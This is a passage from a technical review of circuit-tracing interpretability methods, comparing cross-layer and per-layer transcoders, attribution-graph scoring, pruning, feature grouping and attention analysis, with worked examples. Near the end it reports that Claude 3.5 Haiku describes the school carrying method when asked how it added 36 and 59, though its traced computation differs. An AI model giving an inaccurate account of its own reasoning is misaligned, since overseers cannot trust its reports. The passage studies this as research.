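Once the researcher adds the errors back, every output matches the original exactly. This doesn't show that the CLT is accurate, because a CLT that predicted zero for every MLP would match too, with the errors containing everything the MLPs do. The match also holds only for this prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that the errors are specific to the input, and Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and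 diverges from it further away. Researchers need intervention experiments to find out whether the original model would respond to a change in the same way as the local replacement model.

The constants remove every nonlinear step except the features' own thresholds, so everything between one feature and the next is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, as in the earlier graphs of Ge and colleagues.

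### Calculating the edges

The graph has four kinds of node: active features, the prompt's tokens, errors, and candidate next tokens. A feature that is active at two positions has a node at each. Token and error nodes have no inputs.

Let $s$ be a feature that reads at layer $\ell_s$ and has activation $a_s$, and let $t$ be a feature that reads at a later layer $\ell_t$ with encoder direction $e_t$. The edge between them is

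$$\text{edge}(s \to t) = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} e_t \cdot \big(J^{\ell}\, d_s^{\ell}\big).$$

Here $d_s^{\ell}$ is the direction that $s$ writes to the MLP output at layer $\ell$. The matrix $J^{\ell}$ maps that vector from the position of $s$ after layer $\ell$ to the position of $t$ at layer $\ell_t$. It sums all the routes through the residual stream and the attention heads, using the recorded attention weights. It leaves out routes through MLPs because those appear in the graph as paths through other features.

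The three-layer model is enough to check this by hand. It has one token position and, for simplicity, no attention or normalisation, so $J^{\ell}$ changes nothing. The layer 1 feature has an activation of 2 and writes (1, 0) to the first MLP's output and (0.5, 0.5) to the second's. If the layer 3 feature has the encoder direction (0.3, 0.2), the edge between them is

$$2 \times \big[(1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5)\big] \cdot (0.3, 0.2) = 1.1.$$

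If the token's own vector is (1, 0.3), the layer 3 feature receives these inputs:

| Source | What it adds to the stream before MLP 3 | Edge to the layer 3 feature |
|---|---|---|
| Token | (1, 0.3) | 0.36 |
| Layer 1 feature | (3, 1) | 1.10 |
| Error at MLP 1 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.08 |
| Error at MLP 2 | (0, −0.2) | −0.04 |
| Total | (4.2, 1.2) | 1.50 |

The total is the feature's encoder output. In any attribution graph, a feature's incoming edges add up to its input, so they fully account for how strongly it fires. The layer 2 feature was below its threshold on this token, so it has no node.

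A PLT feature writes to only one MLP output, so the sum in the edge formula shrinks to a single term:

$$\text{edge}(s \to t) = a_s\; e_t \cdot \big(J^{\ell_s}\, d_s\big).$$

With PLTs, the layer 1 feature could contribute only 2 × (1, 0) · (0.3, 0.2) = 0.6 directly. The other 0.5 would have to come from a separate feature at layer 2, which the layer 1 feature would help activate. The CLT's single edge would become a direct edge plus a two-step path.

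The software calculates all the edges into a node with a single backward pass through the model, so the compute required grows in proportion to the number of active features. For long prompts, it can start at the output and repeatedly expand the most influential nodes found so far, stopping at a set number of nodes. It counts any nodes it never reaches as errors.

Leaving out inactive features keeps the graph manageable, but sometimes a feature matters because something has switched it off. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and that features for familiar names suppress them. A graph for a question about a famous person doesn't show the suppressed features unless the analyst adds them. To find such features, the researchers compared pairs of prompts, one about a known person, such as Michael Jordan, and one about an invented person,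 such as Michael Batkin. They looked at features active on at least one prompt in each pair.

### Influence along whole paths

Edges measure only direct effects, so a feature in an early layer may have no edge to the output and still strongly affect it through the features it activates.

To measure this, the researcher first replaces every edge weight by its absolute value and divides it by the total for all edges into the same node. The layer 3 feature above has absolute inputs of 0.36, 1.10, 0.08 and 0.04, which add up to 1.58, so 70% of its input comes from the layer 1 feature. Let $A$ be the matrix of these shares, with one row per receiving node and one column per source. The entries of $A^2$ give the influence along paths of two steps, those of $A^3$ along paths of three steps, and so on. The total influence is

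$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The sum has a finite number of nonzero terms because edges only run from earlier layers to later ones. With absolute values, an input that suppresses a node counts as much as one that excites it. Influence therefore measures how much a node matters, but not whether its effect is positive or negative.

A graph with two features is small enough to work out in full. The prompt supplies all of the input to feature $f_1$. Feature $f_2$ takes 0.75 of its input from $f_1$ and 0.25 from an error node. The output takes 0.6 from $f_2$, 0.3 from $f_1$ and 0.1 from another error node. Each node's influence on the output is then as follows:

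| Node | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_2$ | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| $f_1$ | 0.30 | 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Error node feeding $f_2$ | 0 | 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Error node feeding the output | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Prompt | 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

$f_2$ directly contributes twice as large a share of the output as $f_1$ does, but $f_1$ has more total influence because it also supplies most of the input to $f_2$.

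### Two scores for a graph

Every path to the output begins either at the prompt or at an error node. The replacement score is the share that begins at the prompt, which in this graph is

$$0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.75.$$

The two error nodes account for the remaining 0.25. If the graph includes several candidate next tokens, the score is an average weighted by their probabilities.

The completeness score looks at each node separately. For every feature and for the output, it takes the share of the node's input that doesn't come from errors, then averages these shares. Each feature's weight in the average is its influence on the output, and *Cross-Layer TopK* specifies that the output itself has a weight of 1. Here the shares are 1 for $f_1$, 0.75 for $f_2$ and 0.9 for the output, so the score is

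$$\frac{0.75 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.75 + 1 \times 0.9}{0.75 + 0.6 + 1} = \frac{2.10}{2.35} \approx 0.89.$$

The scores can be much further apart in deeper graphs. Suppose nine features form a chain from the prompt to the output, and the output and each feature take 10% of their input from errors. The completeness score is 0.9, but only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 of the influence on the output starts at the prompt rather than at an error, so the replacement score is 0.35. Chain length therefore matters when comparing PLTs with CLTs, because a dictionary that produces longer chains will get a lower replacement score even if it is equally accurate at every step.

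Error nodes can also block an explanation entirely. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing malware written in scrambled spelling and irregular capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal features got their input. The CLT's training data probably contained little text of this kind.

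A high score doesn't make a graph easy to understand. A graph with every MLP neuron as a node would have no errors and a replacement score of 1, but it would be unreadable. The scores are useful mainly for comparing graphs that have similar numbers of nodes and about equally interpretable features.

### Pruning

Even for a short prompt, the full graph is too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it in two stages. They first rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones until these account for 80% of the total. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the receiving node's input by that node's influence. They keep the highest-scoring edges until these account for 98% of the total score. In the small graph above, the edge from $f_1$ to $f_2$ has a score of 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45.

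Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges, while the completeness score falls by only about 20%. The researcher counts everything that pruning removed as error when calculating a pruned graph's scores. For example, if pruning removed $f_2$ from the small graph, the replacement score would fall from 0.75 to 0.3.

The thresholds are a matter of judgement. Ameisen and colleagues chose them by hand to keep graphs readable without losing important paths, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* still used the same values in 2026. For a prompt that asks the 18-layer model to complete the acronym of the International Advanced Security Group, the node threshold had these effects:

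| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Each removed node lowers completeness more as the graph gets smaller. Going from 236 to 137 nodes lowers completeness by 0.04, while going from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12. Many prompts give much larger graphs than this one. Ameisen and colleagues report that a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

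### Grouping features into supernodes

Analysts group features with similar roles into supernodes to turn a pruned graph into a diagram that fits on a page. Ameisen and colleagues do this for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", responding to it in different cases and contexts. The analysts treat them as one because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym and all three features excite the same later nodes. In the finished diagram, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each have a supernode, which leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right place. These lead to features that promote "DAG".

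Features often divide a concept more finely than an explanation needs. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the CLT grew. Instead, a group of features promotes "during", and different members are active on different prompts.

An edge between two supernodes has to combine many edges between their members. Some members get most of their input from other members of the same group, so they say little about what drives the group from outside. (In a group of three "Digital" features, for example, one might mainly excite the other two.) Ameisen and colleagues therefore weight each receiving feature by the share of its input that comes from outside the group. If $r_t$ is this share, the edge from supernode $S$ to supernode $T$ is

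$$\frac{\sum_{t \in T} r_t \sum_{s \in S} A_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} r_t}.$$

Suppose $T$ has two members. One takes half its input from $S$ and half from other outside nodes, so its $r_t$ is 1. The other takes 0.8 of its input from the first member and 0.2 from $S$, so its $r_t$ is 0.2. The combined edge is (1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 1.2 = 0.45, whereas a plain average would give 0.35.

Researchers mostly group related features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder directions or by their connections, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

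Ameisen and colleagues calculated replacement and completeness scores for whole graphs, before and after pruning, but not for the supernode diagrams. In these diagrams, the analyst deliberately omits necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem", so the graph's scores don't measure how much of the behaviour the diagram explains.

### What constant attention leaves out

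In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which the method treats as given.

An attention head does two jobs. It decides which earlier positions to read from, and it copies information from them. To decide, it compares the vector at the current position (the query) with the vector at each earlier position (the key) and gives each pair a score:

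$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k.$$

In each attention head, a softmax function turns the scores for all positions into attention weights that add up to 1. The edges of an attribution graph include the information that heads copy between positions, but the attention weights are held constant. The graph therefore shows what information moved between positions but not why the weights had the values they did.

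Sometimes the main thing to explain is why the model attends to a particular word. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from features on the first "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. Researchers already had a fuller explanation for small models, in which an induction head attends to "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the current word.

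Ameisen and colleagues found a similar gap after asking Haiku when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. In the graph, the answer "B" comes from features on the letter B in the question. The graph doesn't show how the model chose B over A or C, which is the step that requires knowing the date. They found many prompts on which this gap made the graph essentially useless.

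Sharing features across layers doesn't help explain attention, because both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders replace only the MLPs. *DifFRACT* (2026), a newer paper that traces circuits in image generators, also holds attention constant.

### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used features to explain the scores themselves. If the vectors at the query and key positions are both sums of features, multiplying out the formula turns the score into a sum over pairs:

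$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,\,j} a_i\, a_j\, \big(v_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms involving biases and errors}.$$

Feature $i$, with direction $v_i$, is active at the query position, and feature $j$, with direction $v_j$, is active at the key position. Each term is the amount by which one pair of features raises or lowers the attention score. With a hundred active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions, so the researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest.

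They also needed to know which heads carry a given edge. This is hard to work out in a graph built from transcoders, because information can pass through several heads in a row on its way from one feature to another. If a model has 16 heads per layer, information can take 17 routes through each layer (any of the heads, or straight along the residual stream). Over ten layers that makes about two trillion routes, not counting the different positions it could pass through.

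Kamath and colleagues avoided this by putting features at every layer, so that an edge never crosses more than one attention block. They tried three ways of doing so. Two of them, a kind of transcoder for attention layers and SAEs on the attention outputs, let errors accumulate until error nodes dominated the graphs. They therefore chose SAEs on the residual stream at each layer. The part of an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ that runs through head $h$ is then

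$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^{\top}\, W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\big)\, \alpha_h,$$

where $\alpha_h$ is the head's attention weight between the two positions and $W_{OV}^{h}$ is the matrix it applies when copying.

This loses much of the benefit of transcoders. Edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. Features also no longer span layers, so a concept that persists through ten layers will again tend to need a node in each. For now, a researcher who wants to explain attention this way has to accept the kind of graph that CLTs were meant to simplify.

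### What the pairs revealed

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the edges into the output ran through a small set of heads. Two kinds of feature pairs raised these heads' scores for the word "Sally". One kind favours any name, and the other favours names of aunts and uncles. The feature marking "Sally" as an aunt's name came from an earlier step, in which other heads copied information from "Aunt" to the word after it. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed this feature in the scores of 3% to 10% of the model's heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead.

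This broadly confirms the known account of induction, except that Haiku relies on the meaning of the words as well as on matching them. The explanation is still partial because it doesn't cover the role of position, even though a model should presumably use the most recent aunt if the text mentions two.

For the multiple-choice question, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features on the option containing 1945. These heads usually attend to correct answers in any text, and more strongly when the context calls for choosing an option. Weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. Kamath and colleagues could not fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs coming from the question.

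The most informative case had previously been unexplained. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The graphs for the two prompts trace back to much the same features on the word "banana" and don't make clear why the answers differ. They differ because one set of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another set does so when they clash. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the input to these heads was enough to change "Yes" to "No". The same heads also helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. A graph that adds all heads together, as the original attribution graphs do, can't show this mechanism even if its features are perfect.

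The method explains attention scores rather than attention weights. Since the weights add up to 1, a head may attend to "Sally" because its score there is high or because its scores everywhere else are low. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the pairs for every position, including pairs that lower a score, but they have to look for the important ones by hand. Establishing what a head does on other prompts also requires other evidence. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for examining individual heads.

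### Replacing the attention layers too

An alternative is to train a sparse replacement for attention, as transcoders are for MLPs. A single attention head may take part in several unrelated behaviours, and one behaviour may be spread over several heads. To address this, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement called Lorsa in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. It has thousands of heads per layer, only a few of which are active on a given token. Each head's output at a position is one number times a fixed vector, like that of a transcoder feature, so the head can serve as a node in an attribution graph.

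The same group, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, combined Lorsa heads with transcoders into what it calls complete replacement models. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the website Neuronpedia could generate graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs show Lorsa heads as triangles and transcoder features as circles. For each head, the site lists the query features, key features and query-key pairs that contributed most to its attention from one position to another. This puts the explanation of the attention pattern in the same graph as the rest of the circuit, while keeping the transcoders that Kamath and colleagues had to give up.

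A complete replacement model risks more error because it has to approximate the attention outputs as well as the MLP outputs, and each approximation adds error nodes. Kamath and colleagues rejected two designs of this general kind for that reason. Lorsa may do better, but judging that requires measuring how much influence in its graphs comes from error nodes, and the announcement includes no scores.

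### Making the model's attention simpler

Both of these remedies leave the model unchanged. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead trained the model further so that it attends to fewer positions. They gave every possible connection between two positions an on–off switch that depends on the query and key. Training then reduced the expected number of switches that were on, as long as the model's prediction loss stayed below a set limit.

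GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention connections, and its loss rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50. The larger OLMo-7B used 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29, also a slight increase. The researchers then used CLTs to build attribution graphs. With sparse attention, these graphs needed 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. In one example, five heads did the work of more than 40 in the original model.

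Because so few heads are involved, a researcher can identify the ones that contribute to an edge while still using features that span layers. But the resulting circuit describes the retrained model. A similar loss doesn't show that the original computes its answers in the same way, and the training favors simpler computations where they exist. The tests also used short texts (64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo), so they don't show whether attention can stay this sparse when the relevant information is thousands of tokens away.

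## Does sharing features make circuits smaller and more complete?

The most direct evidence comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who trained both kinds of dictionary on their 18-layer model, a CLT with 10 million features and a set of PLTs with 10 million in total. They built attribution graphs for the same prompts with each.

### Shorter paths

Ameisen and colleagues measure a graph's simplicity by the average number of steps from the prompt to the output, counting each path in proportion to its influence. In the two-feature graph of the previous section, two-step paths carry 0.30 of the influence from the prompt and three-step paths carry 0.45, so the average length is

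$$\frac{2 \times 0.30 + 3 \times 0.45}{0.30 + 0.45} = 2.6.$$

A shorter path gives the analyst fewer links to interpret. They report the following figures for two example prompts:

| Prompt | Measure | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analogy about capital cities | Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| "Examiner interviews are available via" (telephone) | Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| | Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

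Each of these numbers comes from a single graph. Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the measures over 260 passages of ordinary text, but they report the averages only in charts. They consider shorter paths one of the CLT's most important advantages. Switching from PLTs to a CLT improved the graph scores more than any other change of method. Adding features also brought large but diminishing gains.

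The path-length measure leaves out influence that starts at error nodes. Long paths lose more of their influence to errors than short ones do, so the measure probably understates how much longer the PLTs' paths are.

### Why the replacement score rises so much more

In the telephone example, the two completeness scores are almost the same. On average, weighted by influence, a node gets about 20% of its input from errors in the CLT graph and 22% in the PLT graph. The replacement scores differ widely because errors multiply along a path, as in the nine-feature chain of the previous section.

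A rough calculation shows how much of the gap comes from path length. If every step passes on a share of influence equal to the completeness score, paths of the average lengths above would retain

$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \quad \text{(CLT)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40 \quad \text{(PLTs)}.$$

The measured replacement scores were 0.61 for the CLT graph and 0.37 for the PLT graph. Shortening the PLTs' paths to 2.3 steps would raise their estimated score from 0.40 to 0.56, while raising their completeness score to the CLT's would increase the estimate only to 0.44. The estimates are close to the measured scores partly by luck, because the path lengths come from a different prompt and real graphs mix paths of many lengths. Still, the comparison suggests that the CLT graph scores higher mainly because its paths have fewer steps, and only slightly because each step has less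 error.

The replacement score is therefore weak as independent evidence for CLTs. A CLT that skipped a step the model really takes would also avoid the error that step would have added, and its score would rise. (A later section examines whether this happens.)

Draye and colleagues report high replacement scores (about 0.8) and completeness scores (about 0.95) for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but without PLTs for comparison, we can't tell how much sharing features contributed.

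### Matching the model's output

The replacement model is a harder test than the graph scores because it runs without error terms. With the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT), it predicted the same next token as the original model 50% of the time. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with the same total number of features matched the original less often.

Ameisen and colleagues also tried using the model's own neurons, setting every neuron whose activation fell below a threshold to zero. A higher threshold leaves neurons that are easier to interpret but discards more of the computation. For the graph comparisons, they chose the threshold at which the neurons scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from their smallest dictionaries.

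They compared the dictionaries themselves on reconstruction error, sparsity and two interpretability ratings from a language model. The CLTs beat the PLTs on every measure, and both were far better than neurons at any threshold. The neuron baseline probably understates how well neurons can do, because it deletes the weak ones without the linear corrections that Shabalin and Piotrowski mostly used.

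### The comparison at equal cost

Giving both methods 10 million features favours the CLT, because each of its features has more parameters. Both methods use 17 encoder matrices, but the CLT has 153 decoder matrices while the PLTs have 17, so the CLT has five times as many parameters in total. A researcher could train PLTs with 50 million features using roughly the same training compute as the CLT.

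Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about equally well on others. A CLT needs far fewer features than a PLT to reach the same performance, which makes up for the extra compute each feature requires. They concluded that CLTs use compute at least as efficiently as PLTs, and probably more efficiently, even without sparse decoding.

CLTs also did better than PLTs in the replications on smaller models that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath collected. On GPT-2, CLTs generally had better replacement scores for a given number of active features, even when the two had the same number of parameters. CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B. But the researchers add that the PLTs were "not dramatically worse", which suggests a smaller advantage than the telephone example does.

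They also tested skip transcoders, which are PLTs with the linear skip connection described earlier, as a way to get the same benefit with fewer parameters. Suppose a feature at layer 1 writes a direction into the residual stream. The linear map at layer 5 acts on the whole residual stream, so it turns that direction into part of the layer 5 prediction. The layer 1 feature thus has an effective decoder direction at layer 5, as it would in a CLT, without any additional parameters of its own.

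Skip transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs better than ordinary PLTs with the same number of active features. On GPT-2, however, their replacement scores were usually no better and often worse. They seemed to help somewhat on Llama, though less than CLTs did. The researchers attribute this to the linear map also carrying forward errors from earlier layers. Reconstruction error fully reflects whatever the map gets right, whereas the replacement score counts only the part that comes from features.

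A CLT feature's later directions depend only on that feature's activation, so they can't pick up errors in this way. This may partly explain why CLTs do better, but the researchers still consider it an open question why cross-layer connections help and what they correspond to in the model.

### A chain of Copenhagens

Sharing features makes circuits smaller partly because models represent the same concept in several layers. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". The PLT graph contains a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features, each helping to activate the next. In the CLT graph, Copenhagen features at layer 1 replace the whole path.

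They call this pattern amplification. A model might need it because, in many models, the length of the residual stream vector grows exponentially with depth. The model normalises this vector before each block reads it, so anything written early shrinks relative to the rest.

If the stream grows by 10% per layer, it is about five times as long after 17 layers. A Copenhagen direction that the model wrote only once, at the start, would then reach a late block at a fifth of its original strength relative to the stream. Later MLPs have to write the direction again to keep the city readable.

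Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner observed this growth in GPT-2 and other model families. They conjectured that it lets a model make room for new information, because a layer can write the new information at a larger scale instead of erasing the old, which becomes small by comparison. Ameisen and colleagues found the same growth in their 18-layer model.

This explains why PLTs can need many nodes for one concept, even though a transcoder feature can reach any later layer directly. In a PLT, each MLP that rewrites Copenhagen needs its own feature, while a CLT feature can predict all the rewriting from a single activation. The Copenhagen chain is only one example, so it doesn't show how common chains of this length are.

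Long chains also break easily. If the PLT at one layer has no Copenhagen feature, the analyst reaches an error node there and can't trace the path further back. If each of the seven dictionaries independently has a 90% chance of containing the required feature, the chance that all seven links are present is only 0.9⁷ ≈ 48%.

This simplification may leave out part of the model's computation. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features keep reinforcing each other across layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the CLT graph misrepresents how the model works. But PLTs are also approximations, so their graph doesn't prove that the reinforcement is real.

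### No clear advantage in vision transformers

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos et al., 2026) found much less difference between the two methods. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. The CLIP models in this study also have a summary token, whose final vector represents the whole image. CLIP classifies an image by comparing that vector with vectors for the class names.

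The researchers trained CLTs and PLTs on a 12-layer CLIP model and replaced the MLP outputs with the transcoders' predictions, letting errors build up from layer to layer. They did this for the summary token alone and for all tokens. The table shows the percentage of images the model classified correctly.

| Dataset | Original model | Dictionary | Summary token, all layers | All tokens, last five layers | All tokens, all layers |
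|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | PLTs | 61.40 | 61.10 | 53.89 |
| | | CLT | 61.74 | 62.08 | 51.12 |
| COCO | 43.12 | PLTs | 43.22 | 42.96 | 39.54 |
| | | CLT | 43.36 | 43.10 | 39.12 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | PLTs | 80.46 | 80.02 | 70.10 |
| | | CLT | 80.86 | 80.44 | 68.90 |

The CLT was ahead by less than one percentage point in the two easier settings, but behind by 0.4 to 2.8 points when the researchers replaced every MLP output on every token.

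Their measurements of where the CLT's predictions come from suggest one reason. Let $c_{i \to j}$ be the part of the prediction $\hat{y}_j$ for layer $j$ that comes from features at layer $i$. They score each source layer by

$$\frac{c_{i \to j} \cdot \hat{y}_j}{\|\hat{y}_j\|^2},$$

and the scores of all the source layers add up to 1. For patch tokens, most of the total came from the layer's own features. For the summary token, it was spread over many earlier layers. Features that reach across layers have little to offer on patch tokens if each layer there mostly does new work.

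Sparsity may matter too. These dictionaries keep 128 active features per layer on each token, about 25 times as many as the CLT for the 18-layer language model. With so many features available at every layer, PLTs have room to represent a concept repeatedly.

Chatzoudis and colleagues measured classification accuracy and didn't build attribution graphs. Their results are evidence against CLTs being generally better at matching a model's output, but they don't show whether CLTs shorten the paths in a circuit.

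### The grouping that remains

A graph with short paths can still be very wide. Sharing features across layers removes copies of a concept in different layers, but it doesn't merge features that represent narrower cases of one concept. For example, in the acronym circuit from the previous section, the supernode that promotes a word's initial "D" contains six CLT features.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that a CLT graph for Gemma 2 2B on a short factual prompt usually has 600 to 5,000 features. It cites an estimate that an experienced analyst needs about two hours to read one such graph. The paper's technique, which first appeared in November 2025, groups the features automatically.

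It starts from the prompt under study, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A language model picks out the main concepts and writes four or five similar sentences about them, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". The software runs each feature in the graph on these probe prompts and records where it is most active. Fixed rules then assign the feature a role:

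- A feature that peaks on the same content word in nearly every probe detects that word, for example "Texas".
- A feature that peaks on several related content words represents a broader concept.
- A feature that is active across most of a sentence represents a relationship.
- A later-layer feature that peaks on words such as "is" or "the" promotes an output, and the rules name it after a nearby content word.

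Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The probes matter because one prompt can be misleading. On the Dallas prompt, one feature peaks on "is" and looks like a detector for that word. On the probes it also peaks on "the" and "as", and the next word is "capital" each time. The rules therefore label it as a feature for saying "capital".

The Dallas graph had 1,182 features after an initial selection by influence, and the method grouped 458 of them into eight supernodes. A person had already simplified the same graph by hand to 21 features in five supernodes. When everything outside the supernodes counts as error, the automatic version scores 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the manual version. The automatic version covers more of the graph mostly because it keeps 22 times as many features.

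### Testing the automatic groups

Scores of this kind don't show whether the labels are right, so Birardi and Paulo tested the labels by intervention. For each of the other 49 states, they gave the model the same question about a city in that state, suppressed the state's features, and amplified the Dallas, Texas and Austin features from the Dallas graph. If the labels are right, the model should answer "Austin".

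| Amplified features | States redirected to Austin | Success per combination tried | Average number amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 | 30.1% | 96.5 |
| Human groups | 38 of 49 | 26.2% | 4.0 |
| The 100 most influential features | 6 of 49 | 12.2% | 100 |
| Human groups with shuffled labels | 0 of 49 | 0% | 3.4 |

Randomly chosen features also never worked. So the automatic groups did about as well as the human ones, though they needed many more features.

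The gap between 40 states and 6 exaggerates the value of the labels. With labelled groups, the researchers could amplify the city, state and capital features alone or in any combination. They tried all seven options and counted a state as a success if any of them worked. The most influential features had no labels, so the researchers could try them only as a single group. The success rates per combination, 30.1% against 12.2%, are a fairer comparison. Shuffling the labels is a better control because it kept the same features and the same seven tries. It never produced a success, so the labels clearly matter, at least for the human groups.

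Birardi and Paulo then tested swaps between all pairs of states and in three other domains. Choosing the best combination and strength for each pair, they redirected the answer in 72.8% of swaps between states, 77.8% between book authors, 41.7% between company founders and 18.9% between painters. Neither random features nor the most influential ones exceeded 8% in any domain. When they always amplified all three kinds of feature at one fixed strength, the rates for the labelled groups fell to 31.5%, 5.6%, 23.5% and 3.3%, respectively. Features for the entity named in the prompt often made the swap less effective.

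The technique takes 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on a single GPU, from generating the graph to grouping its features. But Birardi and Paulo tuned its thresholds by hand on trial circuits and tested it only on factual questions that take two steps to answer. Their attempt in French failed until they added French function words to the rules.

Automatic grouping could also weaken the case for CLTs. The rules merge features by role and name, regardless of layer, so they might also merge a chain of seven Copenhagen features into one supernode. An analyst could then get much of the visual simplicity of a CLT from PLTs, which take less compute. The underlying PLT graph would still lose influence to errors at every step, and a missing feature could still break the chain. Birardi and Paulo tested only a CLT, so it is unknown how well grouping would work with PLTs.

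## What the first circuit studies found

In March 2025, two Anthropic papers presented the first attribution graphs made with CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues, who introduced the method, tried it on a few short prompts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used it to study ten kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In most cases, the researchers then tested the graph by changing features in the original model. They usually reversed a group of features by setting each activation to a negative multiple of its normal value. The next section explains how such interventions work and how much they can prove.

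### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. In the graph, features compute the last digit of the sum and its approximate size on separate paths, then combine the two. A person adding on paper would instead add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry the 1.

To learn what each feature does, Ameisen and colleagues recorded its activation on the equals sign for all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted the results on a square with one number along each axis. A feature that depends only on the sum produces diagonal stripes, while one that depends on the last digits produces a repeating grid. The main features on the two paths are:

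| Path | What the first features detect | Lookup feature | Feature for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones digit | A number ending in 6, a number ending in 9 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | Ends in 5 |
| Magnitude | A number near 30, a number near 59 | Near 36 plus near 60 | Near 92 |

The magnitude path also has a second, somewhat more precise branch. Neither path gives the answer alone, since many sums end in 5 and several are near 92. If "near 92" meant 88 to 97, the only sum in that range ending in 5 would be 95. Both paths feed a feature for sums ending in 95, which promotes the answer.

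Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues also asked Haiku how it got 95. Its answer described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for this conversational version of the problem contained the same kinds of features as before, so the answer doesn't match the calculation in the graph.

### Why the sum takes two steps

The lookup features are needed because no feature can recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. A feature's input is a total of separate contributions. If $a$ is the first number and $b$ the second, the input has the form

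$$h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c.$$

Suppose a feature is supposed to fire whenever the sum is 5. It has to fire for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4),$$

because both sides contain $u(1)$, $u(2)$, $v(3)$, $v(4)$ and $2c$. If both terms on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature will therefore also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which are not 5.

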